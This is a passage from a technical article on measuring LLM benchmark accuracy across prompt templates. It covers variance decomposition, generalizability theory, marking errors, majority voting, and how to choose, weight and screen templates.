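For the human marking, Hua and colleagues drew 50 questions from each test and collected one model's answers under all 12 templates. Three students marked each answer, and the majority decided the verdict. On ARC-Challenge, 86 per cent of the questions received the same verdict under every template. The figure was 68 per cent on MATH and 52 per cent on GPQA, where Gemma-2 gave the answers.

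On 24 of the 50 GPQA questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others, so for GPQA Hua and colleagues are too generous in taking their results as evidence that templates hardly affect correctness. Run-to-run noise is unlikely to explain these differences, because they ran the models at temperature zero. A rigid marking script can't explain them either, because people marked the answers.

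Mean accuracy can stay steady even when the results on many individual questions change. If the results on 95 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions were decided by coin tosses under each template, and the other results never changed, the number of correct answers would have a standard deviation of √(95 × 0.25) = 4.9, or only 2.5 percentage points. Gains on some questions offset losses on others, as they did in Sadrieh's tests.

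Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, found the same pattern with 13 models on four tests with free-form answers. They reworded the questions rather than the template, and kept only paraphrases that passed checks for unchanged meaning. Average accuracy mostly moved by 0 to 5 points. To measure changes on individual questions, they compared the verdict on the original wording with the most common verdict across all wordings. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9 per cent by both counts, but the verdicts differed on 23 per cent of the questions. Larger models were generally steadier.

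The standard deviation over templates measures how much a benchmark score depends on the wording of the prompt. Someone who wants to know whether a model will answer a particular question correctly, however a user phrases it, needs to see how its answers to individual questions were marked.

### Marking errors survive averaging

Averaging over templates does not remove the error caused by a marking script that fails on one kind of reply. Suppose two models both answer 80 per cent of a test correctly under each of 12 templates, but five of the templates ask for the answer in a sentence that the script can't read. One model follows this instruction, and the script picks one of the four options at random each time. The model scores 80 per cent under seven templates and 25 per cent under five, so its mean is (7 × 80 + 5 × 25) / 12 = 57 per cent. The other model ignores the instruction, writes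 only the letter and keeps its 80 per cent. Using more templates in the same proportions would leave the same gap of 23 points.

In Hua and colleagues' study, the gap between the two older models, Llama-2 and Mistral, depended on how answers were marked. Averaged over the templates, Llama-2 scored 37 per cent with conventional marking and 56 per cent with the judge, while Mistral scored 61 and 63 per cent. Mistral's lead was therefore 24 points with conventional marking and 7 with the judge. Some of this difference may come from the two methods testing different things, but averaging over templates removed none of it.

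An evaluator can look for such failures before taking the mean by computing, for each template and model, the share of replies from which the script could not extract an answer. This share misses cases like Qwen-3 32B's, where the script extracted an answer but failed to match it, so the evaluator also needs to mark a sample of the replies by hand.

For log-likelihood scoring, Guo and colleagues propose summing the probabilities of the options' first tokens. If the median total for a template is below 0.5, the model would usually have generated something else. The score from such a template can still be informative, as Llama-3.1-8B's 63.1 per cent on MMLU shows, but averaging it with the scores from other templates mixes two different tests.

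## What averaging removes from the error and what it leaves

Even when answers are marked correctly, an average over a limited number of templates and questions differs somewhat from the model's true accuracy. Splitting each mark into parts shows how large this error is, because averaging shrinks the parts at different rates.

### The parts of a single mark

Suppose an evaluator runs N questions under T templates, with every question under every template. This is a crossed design. The mark for question j under template i is then

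Y(i, j) = μ + t(i) + q(j) + e(i, j)

Here μ is the model's mean accuracy over all the wordings and questions that the evaluator has in mind. The template effect t(i) is how far template i moves the accuracy above or below μ. The question effect q(j) is positive for questions that are easier than average for the model and negative for harder ones.

The remainder e(i, j) is whatever these parts don't explain. The model answers some questions correctly with one template and incorrectly with another, as when replacing "Answer:" with "Response:" changed a close choice from C to B. The remainder also includes run-to-run noise.

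The three varying parts have variances σt², σq² and σe². At an accuracy of 0.6, a single mark has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Suppose the template effects have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so that σt² = 0.03² = 0.0009, and σq² is 0.16. That leaves 0.0791 for σe². The template then accounts for less than half a per cent of the variance of a single mark, but it can dominate the error of the average.

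Two tests with the same accuracy can differ in where their variance comes from. *New Report* (2026), a summary of work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compares two BIG-bench Hard tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83 per cent. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on any one question, but their accuracy varied a lot from question to question. On a task about the validity of logical statements, more of the variation came from inconsistent answers to the same question. Repeating each question would therefore reduce the error more on the logic task.

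### The error of the average

The average of all TN marks equals μ, plus the average of T template effects, plus the average of N question effects, plus the average of TN remainders. Averaging k independent numbers divides their variance by k, so

Var(average) = σt²/T + σq²/N + σe²/(TN)

and the standard error is the square root of this.

Adding questions doesn't reduce the template term σt²/T unless each question gets its own randomly drawn template, because all scores under one template share the same template effect. The question term σq²/N stays the same when templates are added, since a hard question stays hard under another template. Only the remainder shrinks when either questions or templates are added.

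For 500 questions under one template, the three terms are 0.0009, 0.00032 and 0.00016. They add up to 0.00138, which gives a standard error of 3.7 points. With ten templates, the terms are 0.00009, 0.00032 and 0.00002, and the standard error is 2.1 points. Adding templates doesn't reduce the 0.00032, so the standard error for 500 questions never falls below 1.8 points.

| Templates | Standard error, questions as a sample | Standard error, questions as the whole subject |
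|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 2 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

The right-hand column is for an evaluator who cares only about these 500 questions. The questions are then fixed, so the question term drops out. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the publication behind the NIST summary, calls accuracy on the fixed questions "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". According to the summary, some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Averaging over templates looks far more effective in the right-hand column, so evaluators should state which of the two accuracies a published error bar describes.

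The usual formula gives a standard error of only 2.2 points for this test, because it leaves out variation between templates. If template effects follow a normal distribution, a 95 per cent interval built from that standard error and centred on one template's score contains μ only about 75 per cent of the time. With 5,000 questions the interval is narrower and contains μ only about 34 per cent of the time.

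Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found this pattern in real data. He took 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply, and had three LLM judges score each match under five prompts. Intervals based on one judge and one prompt covered the average over all judges and prompts reasonably well with 100 matches, but only 78 per cent of the time with 2,000. Both the choice of judge and the wording of the prompt contributed to this failure, because each has an effect that all the matches share.

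### Repeating the same prompt

Let σr² be the part of σe² that comes from run-to-run noise, and σtq² the part that comes from questions reacting differently to different templates. With R runs of every prompt, the last term becomes

(σtq² + σr²/R) / (TN)

so repetition reduces one part of what is often the smallest term. *Beyond the Singular* makes the corresponding point for tests with a single template. There, *Beyond the Singular* (2025) shows, more answers per question drive the variance within a question towards zero, while the variance between questions stays until the evaluator adds questions.

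Repeating runs helps most in the worked example if the whole remainder is run-to-run noise. In that case, ten runs under one template lower the standard error from 3.7 to 3.5 points, while one run under each of ten templates lowers it to 2.1. Epoch AI's 16 runs per model therefore make each model's mean more precise for the prompt Epoch AI uses, but they don't measure how the model would score with another prompt.

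### Estimating the parts from the marks

The table of marks is enough to estimate all three variances. Let S(i) be the accuracy under template i, Q(j) the share of templates under which the model gets question j right, and M the overall average. Then

σe² ≈ sum of (Y(i, j) − S(i) − Q(j) + M)² / ((T − 1)(N − 1))

σt² ≈ variance of the S(i) − σe²/N

σq² ≈ variance of the Q(j) − σe²/T

The subtractions matter because the scores under two templates would differ a little even if neither template were better. In the example, the template accuracies would have a standard deviation of about 3.3 points, compared with 3 for the template effects alone. The correction is much larger on a short test, and an evaluator who skips it will attribute noise to the wording.

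### The difference between two models

For a comparison, what counts is the error of A − B, and any shift that both models share drops out of it. Let ρ be the correlation between the two models' template effects and κ the correlation between their question effects. If the models have equal variances and unrelated remainders, then

Var(A − B) = 2σt²(1 − ρ)/T + 2σq²(1 − κ)/N + 2σe²/(TN)

With one template, the template part of the error has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.0009) = 4.2 points if ρ = 0 and 1.3 points if ρ = 0.9. Averaging over ten templates lowers these figures to 1.3 and 0.4 points. The factor (1 − ρ) keeps only the model-by-template interaction, the share of the template effect that the two models don't have in common.

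To calculate the whole error, we assume κ = 0.75, an invented but plausible value for two models that do badly on roughly the same questions. The table also shows the lead a model needs before a 95 per cent interval for the difference excludes zero.

| Templates | ρ | Standard error of A − B | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.8 points | 9.4 points |
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
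| 10 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

Template effects cancel only if both models get the same templates. If A's developer used one wording and B's developer another, the two template effects are unrelated, and the figures for ρ = 0 apply even to models that react to wording in the same way. This is a problem when readers compare scores from different companies' announcements, especially as several developers have not disclosed their templates.

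Comparing models on the same questions also reduces error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems. For two models that solve about half of them, a comparison that ignores the shared questions needs a gap of 11 points for significance. Either matching the results question by question or averaging repeated answers lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Matching removes most of the question term, so the largest remaining error to reduce is the noise in the answers.

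### Generalizability theory

Educational researchers split the error in exam marks in the same way, because a pupil's mark depends on the tasks, the examiner and the day. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed generalizability theory for this purpose in a 1972 book. They call each source of variation a facet. A G-study estimates how much variance each facet contributes, and a D-study uses those estimates to predict the precision of a planned test, for example one with more examiners and fewer tasks.

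Truong and Koyejo (2025) apply the scheme to AI in *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook. The model corresponds to the pupil, the benchmark question to the task, the human or LLM judge to the examiner, and a run, random seed or prompt variant to the occasion. The estimates in the previous sections were a small G-study, and the tables for different numbers of templates were D-studies.

The theory distinguishes absolute error, which matters for judging whether a model has passed 60 per cent, from relative error, which matters for ranking models. Absolute error includes everything that moves a score, so it includes the full template term σt²/T. Relative error includes only what can change the order of the models, which here is the interaction, σt²(1 − ρ)/T.

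Researchers sum up the quality of a design in the generalizability coefficient

G = σp² / (σp² + σrel²)

where σp² is the variance of the models' true accuracies and σrel² is the relative error variance of one model's score, half of Var(A − B) above. A value of 1 means that the scores reflect only real differences. Suppose the true accuracies of a group of models have a standard deviation of 5 points. With ten templates and ρ = 0.9, G is 0.96. For a group of closely matched models with a standard deviation of 1 point, the same test gives 0.49. The error is unchanged, but there is less to detect, so a high coefficient from a mixed group of strong and weak models says little about a contest between the leaders.

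Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, applies the method to simulated data from a language test. Three models each rate 120 written requests by learners of English on a scale from 0 to 5, five times under each of four wordings of the instructions, which makes 7,200 ratings. The learners' texts are being measured, and the models are the examiners. Because Kishore chose the variances, the results illustrate the arithmetic and aren't evidence about real models.

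Repeated ratings with the same model and wording agreed closely, with a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. But G for a single rating was only 0.74. Averaging over five runs raised it to 0.78, over four wordings with one model to 0.84, and over two wordings with two models to 0.88. The last two designs used fewer calls than the five runs. Averaging over all twelve combinations of wording and model gave 0.93.

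In the simulation, the estimated variance between wordings, σt², was 0.053, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.016 to 0.996. The interval is this wide because the estimate came from only four wordings; Kishore recommends six to ten. The formula for the error of an average is exact, but the value of σt² that an evaluator puts into it may be very imprecise.

With only one template, relative error has a floor that no number of questions can lower. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) reports the same limit for LLM judges, which enter the formula in the same way as templates. It analyses 350,000 judgments by nine judges of 42 systems (14 models in three prompt configurations). On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat tasks, G could not exceed 0.60 with a single judge, however many tasks there were. That ceiling was 0.80 when the panel included only the six current judges. For templates, the corresponding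 floor is the smallest lead that a test with one template and unlimited questions could detect. In the worked example, it is 1.96 × 4.2 = 8.3 points for ρ = 0 and 2.6 points for ρ = 0.9.

### How large the parts are in practice

Messing split the error in MMLU accuracy into components, using 200 questions, four prompt variants, three models, three temperatures and eight runs per combination. Differences between questions within the same category accounted for 72.2 per cent of the variance of the estimated accuracy. All the terms involving the prompt together accounted for 2.7 per cent, and accuracy under the four variants ranged from 83.9 to 85.3 per cent.

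These shares depend on the design, so they are a weaker argument against averaging over templates than they seem. They describe an average that already covers four templates, on only 200 questions. The full MMLU test has about 70 times as many questions, which makes the question term proportionally smaller.

Four random draws from a normal distribution span about two standard deviations, so a range of 1.4 points suggests a σt of about 0.7 points. With this σt in the worked example, the standard error would be 2.3 points with one template and only fall to 1.8 with ten. But on all 14,079 MMLU questions, the usual standard error at 84.6 per cent accuracy is 0.3 points, less than half of the template effect. Averaging over templates therefore helps most on large tests, where the question error is already small.

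The assumed σt of 3 points is also well above Messing's figure. In Hua and colleagues' study, the two older models had a σt below 3 points with an LLM judge and above 3 points with conventional marking, so a σt of 3 points or more is a reason to check the marking before adding templates.

Messing then tested the variance estimates by using them to guide one of three strategies, each given the same number of model calls. The guided strategy began with new questions and then moved on to new prompt variants. A second strategy repeated every call three times, and its error was 1.6 to 2.4 times that of the guided strategy. A third used its calls only on new questions, and its error stopped falling once it had used up the pool of 200. With large numbers of calls, the guided strategy had about half the error of the questions-only strategy.

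The result seems to conflict with Wang's conclusion that noise from repeated answers usually exceeds noise from the choice of questions. Wang based this on more than 100,000 pairs of models on many tests. On a 500-question version of MATH, the standard error from the questions was typically less than half the standard error from the answers.

Messing and Wang measure different things. Messing estimates the accuracy of individual models, where variation in question difficulty contributes fully to the error. Wang compares two models on the same questions, which cancels most of that variation. The tasks differ too, since a model's answers can vary less when it picks a letter on MMLU than when it writes out a solution. Temperature also matters. On CRUXEval, a test of code understanding, Wang found that answer noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and question noise at 0.2, although the total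 was about the same.

Wording explains a larger share of the variance on open-ended tasks, at least when the prompts differ a lot. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 answers to each. The prompt explained 36 per cent of the variance in the ideas' originality, almost as much as the choice of model (41 per cent). For the number of ideas, the prompt explained 4 per cent, and differences between repeated answers to the same prompt explained 34 per cent. But half of the prompts changed the request by adding an example, a creative persona or instructions to reason first. Only four were small edits, so the 36 per cent does not measure sensitivity to small changes in wording alone.

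For comparisons between models, the interaction between model and prompt matters most. Messing estimates it using Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks for models that operate a computer by typed commands. He counts each harness, the software that supplies a model's instructions and tools, as a prompt variant. From results for 17 models under six harnesses, he puts the standard deviation of the interaction between model and harness at 3.5 points. The published error bars, which cover only repeated runs, separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking. Once he included the harness, they separated none. A harness changes far more than a template does, so 3.5 points is probably too high for rewording alone.

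### Errors that more templates leave in place

The question term is the most visible limit on what averaging over templates can achieve. If the variance of the question effects is 0.16 on every test, the floor on the standard error is 1.8 points for 500 questions, 2.8 points for GPQA Diamond's 198 and 7.3 points for the 30 problems of one year's AIME. An evaluator with a short test can average over a hundred templates and still be unable to distinguish two models that are a few points apart.

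The formula also assumes that the templates are a random draw from the wordings of interest. If all ten call for letter-only answers, their average estimates the accuracy for letter-only prompts, and adding more such templates only makes that estimate more precise. Near-copies of a template also reduce the error less than the division by T suggests. If the effects of ten templates correlate at 0.5 with each other, the template part of the standard error is 2.2 points, compared with 0.9 for unrelated templates.

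A faulty marker can show up in the estimates or stay hidden, depending on how many templates it affects. Messing excluded a fifth MMLU prompt, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter and often led to responses that were cut off before they reached an answer. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share of the prompt terms from 2.7 to 70 per cent, a jump large enough for an evaluator to notice. If the same fault affects every template equally, it lowers μ, and the variance between templates stays small.

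Truong and Koyejo describe this as the difference between random and systematic error. A judge that always prefers longer answers can be consistent and still wrong. Kishore built such a bias into the simulated ratings, which rose by 0.23 scale points for each standard deviation of extra length. The generalizability coefficients and the agreement with human raters both looked good, and the bias appeared only when Kishore checked the scores against length.

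Different models can also make the same errors. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons under several prompting strategies and compared the ratings with how much the pupils later learned. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15 per cent of the error, and the models agreed with each other more than with expert raters. Averaging over models and prompts would remove little of this shared error.

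Averaging over templates also leaves in the error caused by leaked test data. Suppose a model would normally get 60 per cent of 500 questions right, but it has memorised the answers to 50 of them from its training data. It would have got about 30 of those right anyway, so it gains about 20 correct answers, which raises its score to 64 per cent under every template that leaves the questions recognisable. This gain doesn't show up in the spread or the standard error. It also doesn't cancel in a comparison with another model, unless that model was trained on the same questions. The remedy is to keep the questions secret. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST started a programme in July 2026 that evaluates models on test data developers cannot access.

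### Averaging scores and voting on answers

An evaluator with answers from several templates could also combine the answers before marking them, by taking the most common one for each question. This is a majority vote, and it gives a different number. Here is a model on three questions with the correct answers C, A and D:

| | Question 1 (C) | Question 2 (A) | Question 3 (D) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
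| Template 1 | C | A | B | 67% |
| Template 2 | C | B | D | 67% |
| Template 3 | A | A | D | 67% |
| Majority vote | C | A | D | 100% |

The average of the three scores is 67 per cent, but the majority vote gets every question right, because each question has two correct answers and one wrong one. A second model that answers correctly all nine times also scores 100 per cent by vote, so voting removes the 33-point difference between the two models' averages. Voting can also lower a score. If a model gives the correct answer to each question under only one template, and the same wrong letter under the other two, its average is 33 per cent and its vote scores 0.

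The pattern follows Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100 per cent as the jury grows. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the theorem to committees of models. If a model had a 60 per cent chance of answering correctly under each template, and the answers were independent, a majority vote would be right 65 per cent of the time with three templates and 75 per cent with eleven. Real gains are smaller because one model's answers under different templates are far from independent. A question that the model can't solve under one template usually stays unsolved under the others.

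In *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (2025), GPT-3.5 answered yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ test under three rewordings and scored 75.2, 65.3 and 60.1 per cent, an average of 66.9. The reported majority vote scored 72.6 per cent, nearly 6 points above the average but below the best single wording. Voting among different models gave a similar result in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). Groups of five models averaged 65.5 per cent, their most common answer was right 78.1 per cent of the time, and the best model in each group reached 84.7.

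Wang gives an example in which a majority vote removes the difference an evaluator wants to measure. Model A has a 60 per cent chance of answering each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, and model B has a 61 per cent chance. With enough repeated answers to each question, the average shows that B is slightly better, but a majority vote over the same answers gives both models 100 per cent.

Voting tests a system made up of the model, several templates and a rule for counting answers. This is the right test for someone who plans to use the model that way and pay for several calls per question. Someone who sends each question once, in a wording chosen more or less at random, will get the average accuracy.

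## Choosing the set of templates

An average over templates estimates a model's accuracy over some population of wordings, and the evaluator defines that population by choosing the templates. Suppose a model scores 64 per cent with templates that state the instruction in full sentences and 58 per cent with terse ones that use only labels such as "Q:" and "A:". Eight full and two terse templates give an average of 62.8 per cent, while two full and eight terse ones give 59.2 per cent, and each average is correct for its own population of wordings.

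Messing treats templates as random draws from all the prompts an evaluator might have used. Nobody has a list of all those prompts, so evaluators build a set and hope it resembles a random sample. They can write the templates by hand, have a language model paraphrase existing ones, generate formats by rule, or combine several kinds of variation.

### Hand-written templates and paraphrases

Writing templates by hand gives the evaluator control over every word. But people rarely write more than a dozen or so, and templates by one author tend to resemble each other.

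A language model can write hundreds of templates for a task. Mizrahi and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo to write an average of more than 200 templates per task for 25 tasks. Ten of the tasks came from LMENTRY, which tests simple language skills such as naming a word without a given letter, and 15 came from BIG-bench Hard. The researchers tried three methods of generating templates, and an annotator checked whether each template was coherent and fitted the task.

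| Method | What GPT-3.5-Turbo did | Valid for LMENTRY | Valid for BIG-bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Reworded an existing template | 88.5% | 85.4% |
| Chain of thought | Described the task, then wrote templates for it, in one call | 96.0% | 81.3% |
| Gradual | Described the task, wrote an instruction from sample inputs and outputs, then turned it into a template, in three calls | 78.8% | 85.9% |
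| All | | 90.0% | 84.5% |

No method was best on both benchmarks. A second annotator checked 375 of the templates and agreed with the first on more than 90 per cent of them.

Mizrahi and colleagues then tested whether this checking was necessary. They ranked the models by average accuracy with and without the invalid templates and compared the two orders using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders. Tau was 0.98 on both benchmarks, excluding one LMENTRY task where they suspected an error in the marking script. They conclude that evaluators may not need to check paraphrases by hand.

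This holds for the order of the models, but not necessarily for their scores. If one template in ten is invalid and every model scores zero with it, a mean of 60 per cent falls to 54 and a mean of 50 falls to 45, but the order stays the same. The result also comes from sets of about 200 templates, where a single bad one has little effect on the mean. In a set of ten, it has a tenth of the weight, and checking all ten templates takes only a few minutes.

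Validity can also be a matter of degree. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had three annotators rate whether pairs of paraphrased instructions for LLM judges required the same evaluation task, and the average rating was 76 out of 100.

Automatic checks work for some kinds of paraphrase and not for others. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 reword test material in five prescribed ways, and people annotated 4,452 of the paraphrases. The researchers then built filters that checked whether a paraphrase followed the instruction, kept the meaning and sounded natural. Measured against the annotators' labels, the filters had an F1 score of 91 out of 100 for changes to a more formal style, but only 54 for switches between active and passive voice, partly because the annotators often disagreed with each other.

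### Formats by rule and combinations

A grammar of formatting choices, like the one Sclar and colleagues wrote, avoids the problem of changed meaning because the words stay the same. It also defines the population exactly, as every format the rules allow. However, the average then covers only formatting.

Software can apply the same idea to wording. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) describes banks of templates generated with the tool PromptSuite, which varied the instruction and the separators but kept the question and the answer format fixed. The researchers drew 24 templates at random from each bank to make their decisions and another 24 to test those decisions, ignoring any test template that had appeared in the first draw. The templates are a random sample from a stated population, although the tool's makers and users still decided what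 the banks contain.

Habba, Arviv and colleagues, in *DOVE*, combined several kinds of variation in one large dataset of model answers:

| What varies | Number of values | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Option labels | 6 | A, B, C; Roman numerals; Greek letters |
| Separator between options | 7 | New line, comma, "or" |
| Order of options | 6 | Original, alphabetical, by length |
| Wording of the instruction | 13 | "Please answer the following question:" |
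| Solved examples | 2 | None, five |

Multiplying these numbers gives 6,552 prompts for every question, half of them zero-shot. Habba and colleagues took 100 questions from each of 78 datasets, including the subjects of MMLU, and ran five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. This produced about 250 million answers and took roughly 5,000 hours of GPU time. They scored each answer by finding the answer option closest to it in meaning.

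Habba and colleagues tested every combination of prompt choices, so they could isolate the effect of one choice by averaging over the others. The wording of the instruction alone changed Mistral-7B's accuracy by 8 per cent. Greek letters were the best option labels for the OLMo model but only the third best for Mistral. Each model also answered some questions correctly under every prompt and others incorrectly under every prompt, so changing the template can affect its score only through the remaining questions.

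OLMo had the widest range of scores, from 1 to 99 per cent on HellaSwag. The choice of option orders may have contributed to this. The appendix lists seven orders rather than six, including one that always puts the correct option first and one that always puts it last. A model that always picks the first option scores 100 per cent with one of these orders and 0 with the other. Its average over the two is 50 per cent, twice the expected score from guessing among four options.

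Such orders are useful for studying a model's preference for certain positions, but they don't belong in a set for measuring accuracy, because the evaluator needs the answer key to construct them. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) reports the same fault in an earlier version of its benchmark for LLM judges. The correct candidate always came first, so a judge that always replied "A" looked perfect. The benchmark now presents every pair in both orders.

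### When templates are interchangeable

The error formulas for an average assume that the templates in the set are interchangeable. According to Messing, this requires all templates to have the same task, inserted question and options, answer format, level of reasoning and marking method. Templates that differ only in formatting or careful rewording meet this condition, but templates that change the request do not.

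When a set mixes templates that call for an immediate answer with templates that say "Think step by step", the proportion of each can determine which model scores higher. Suppose model A scores 50 per cent when it answers immediately and 80 per cent when it reasons first, while model B scores 60 and 66 per cent. If one template in four allows reasoning, A averages 57.5 per cent and B 61.5. If three in four do, A averages 72.5 per cent and B 64.5. Messing recommends treating the change from direct answers to chain of thought as a separate factor in the design, which here means reporting two averages for each model, one for each kind of template.

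If one template in a set asks for only the letter of the answer and the rest read "Answer the question below", that template lowers some models' scores more than others'. It stops an ordinary chat model from writing out its working but affects a reasoning model less.

The instruction also changes the form of the reply, which affects scoring. With log-likelihood scoring, for example, asking the model to answer only with one of the options doubled Gemma-2-9B's score on MMLU. A difference in score between this template and the others may therefore come from the model's reasoning, the scoring method, or both.

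A benchmark can keep the answer format constant by making it part of the test. *Toward the Evaluation of Large Language Models Considering Score Variance* (Sakai, Nohejl and colleagues, 2024) provides several instruction templates for each of its English and Japanese tasks, along with regular expressions, text patterns that restrict what counts as an answer.

### Weights and near-duplicates

A plain mean gives every template the same weight. More generally, the average is

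A = w(1)S(1) + w(2)S(2) + … + w(T)S(T)

where the weights w(i) add up to 1 and S(i) is the accuracy under template i. Equal weights look neutral, but near-duplicates undermine them. Two of the 13 instructions in DOVE are "Please answer the following question:" and "Please address the following question:", and a third begins "Could you provide a response to". Another three open with "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers)". Each of these families has three times the weight of a wording that appears once.

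Including several variants of one wording can change the average considerably. Suppose a model scores 70 per cent with each of seven variants of one wording, and 60 per cent with each of three templates that are worded differently. The plain mean over the ten templates is 67 per cent. Averaging the seven variants first, and then averaging over the four distinct wordings, gives 62.5 per cent. Both are valid averages, but an evaluator who uses the plain mean should have a reason for counting one wording seven times.

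To predict how well a model will serve its users, an evaluator could instead weight each template by how often people write that way. Benchmark prompts are probably a poor guide to how often they do. In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), a study of how models respond to political prompts, annotators saw a real user's prompt, one written by a language model and one made from a template, and ranked them by how likely a person was to have written them. The real prompt came first in 39 per cent of cases, the language model's in 36 per cent and the templated one in 25 per cent.

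The weights are hard to get because, as Chataigner and colleagues point out, privacy restricts access to records of what users type. They instead took five kinds of rewording from research on language: changed prepositions, synonyms, active or passive voice, formal style and African American English. They reworded the questions, not the templates, but their results show how much the weights could matter. On MMLU questions, synonyms raised Falcon-7B-Instruct's accuracy by 6 per cent relative to the original wording, compared with an average of about 2 per cent over all five kinds. Free paraphrases, which models generated without being told what kind of change to make, gave a similar average but hid these differences and left out some kinds of variation.

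Unequal weights also make the average less precise. The template part of its variance becomes σt² × (w(1)² + … + w(T)²) instead of σt²/T. With weights of 0.6 for one template and 0.1 for each of four others, the sum of squares is 0.40, so the five templates reduce this variance only as much as 2.5 equally weighted ones would. Equal weights on clearly distinct wordings are easier to defend for a general ranking of models. Weights based on usage make more sense for a company that has records of its own users' prompts.

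### Wordings that resemble a model's training text

Templates from a public collection may also favour models trained on that collection. Mizrahi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sun, Shaib and Wallace, who found that models did better with instructions from their training data than with new paraphrases.

To test whether such leaks explained their results, Mizrahi and colleagues also ran the models on 14 tasks from BIG-bench Lite, with 7 to 12 templates per task that people had written after the models were trained. The models were sensitive to the wording of these templates too, so leaked templates probably did not cause the sensitivity. Familiar wording could still give some models an advantage over others, which this test did not measure.

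Paraphrases by a language model raise a similar concern, because many developers train their models on text from other models. Alpaca, one of the models in the study, was trained on instructions and answers written by an older OpenAI model, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's paraphrases could have given it an advantage. The scores show no such advantage. On 7 of the 10 LMENTRY tasks, Alpaca-13B's score with the benchmark's original templates was more than one standard deviation above its average over all the paraphrases.

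Chataigner and colleagues reduced the risk by using two models from different companies to write the paraphrases and testing neither of them. An evaluator can easily do the same, although a tested model may still have been trained on text that one of the two generated.

### Unsuitable templates and screening

Jiang, Huang and Aizawa (2024) argue against averaging because an inappropriate template, such as an English prompt given to a model that knows only Japanese, can lower a model's mean. *JMedBench*, their benchmark of Japanese biomedical tasks, therefore reports each model's best score over four templates.

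For example, a model that knows only Japanese might score 40 per cent with each of three Japanese templates and 24 per cent with an English one, while a bilingual model scores 38 per cent with each of the four. The bilingual model has the higher mean, 38 per cent to 36, but a hospital that writes all its prompts in Japanese would do better with the Japanese-only model.

The mean is misleading here only because the set contains a template that the hospital would never use. If the evaluator is interested only in Japanese prompts, the English template should not be in the set. If users write in both languages, the model's weakness in English should lower its score. The evaluator can decide which languages to include before running any model.

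In Jiang and colleagues' own zero-shot results, the English template usually did slightly better than the two Japanese templates that gave the question in a standard form or with an added instruction, but the differences among these three were small. The exception was a "minimal" template. For multiple-choice tests, it contained only the question, without the answer options, although the evaluators still scored the probability of each option. It therefore fails the condition that all templates insert the same content, and a rule written in advance would have excluded it. The benchmark also has only one template of each type, so it can't separate the effect of a type from that of its particular wording, a limitation that Jiang and colleagues acknowledge.

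Bellibatlu and colleagues give an example of such a rule for the instructions of LLM judges. A program checks that two paired templates allow the same set of answers, that "yes" means the same thing in both, that each uses the vocabulary of its own task, and that they aren't near-duplicates. They learned that they needed to check for reversed answers when one template in their earlier version inverted the answers and made every judge look less consistent than it was.

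Evaluators have to set the rule for choosing templates before they see the scores. Otherwise they can, even without meaning to, remove the templates that lower a favoured model's score.

Passing such checks does not prove that two templates mean the same thing. Bellibatlu and colleagues had no independent judge compare their 40 pairs of instructions, and they list several differences that the program can't rule out. Within a pair, the starting position of the query differed by as much as 37 per cent of the template's length, and the reading difficulty by as much as 3.7 school grades. One phrasing may also be more common in a particular model's training data. With only a dozen benchmark templates, a person can check directly whether they mean the same thing.

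Screening should not remove a template merely because a model scores poorly on it. If the template expresses the same request as the others in words people might reasonably use, the low score is part of what the average is meant to measure.

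## Assigning templates to questions and deciding how many are needed

In a crossed design, which pairs every question with every template, ten templates and 500 questions require 5,000 answers from each model, so ranking 20 models requires 100,000. This is expensive with reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens per answer.

An evaluator can reduce the number of model runs by working out how few templates are enough, by assigning each question its own template, or by collecting only some of the scores and estimating the rest.

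### How many templates are enough

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *RELIABLEEVAL*, propose a recipe for finding the number of prompt variants a test needs. They call a sample of variants reliable if its mean and variance are close to the values over all variants with the same meaning. The recipe has four steps:

1. Choose a margin, the largest acceptable error, and a risk, the acceptable chance of exceeding it. Lior and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.01, which is one percentage point of accuracy, and a risk of 0.1.
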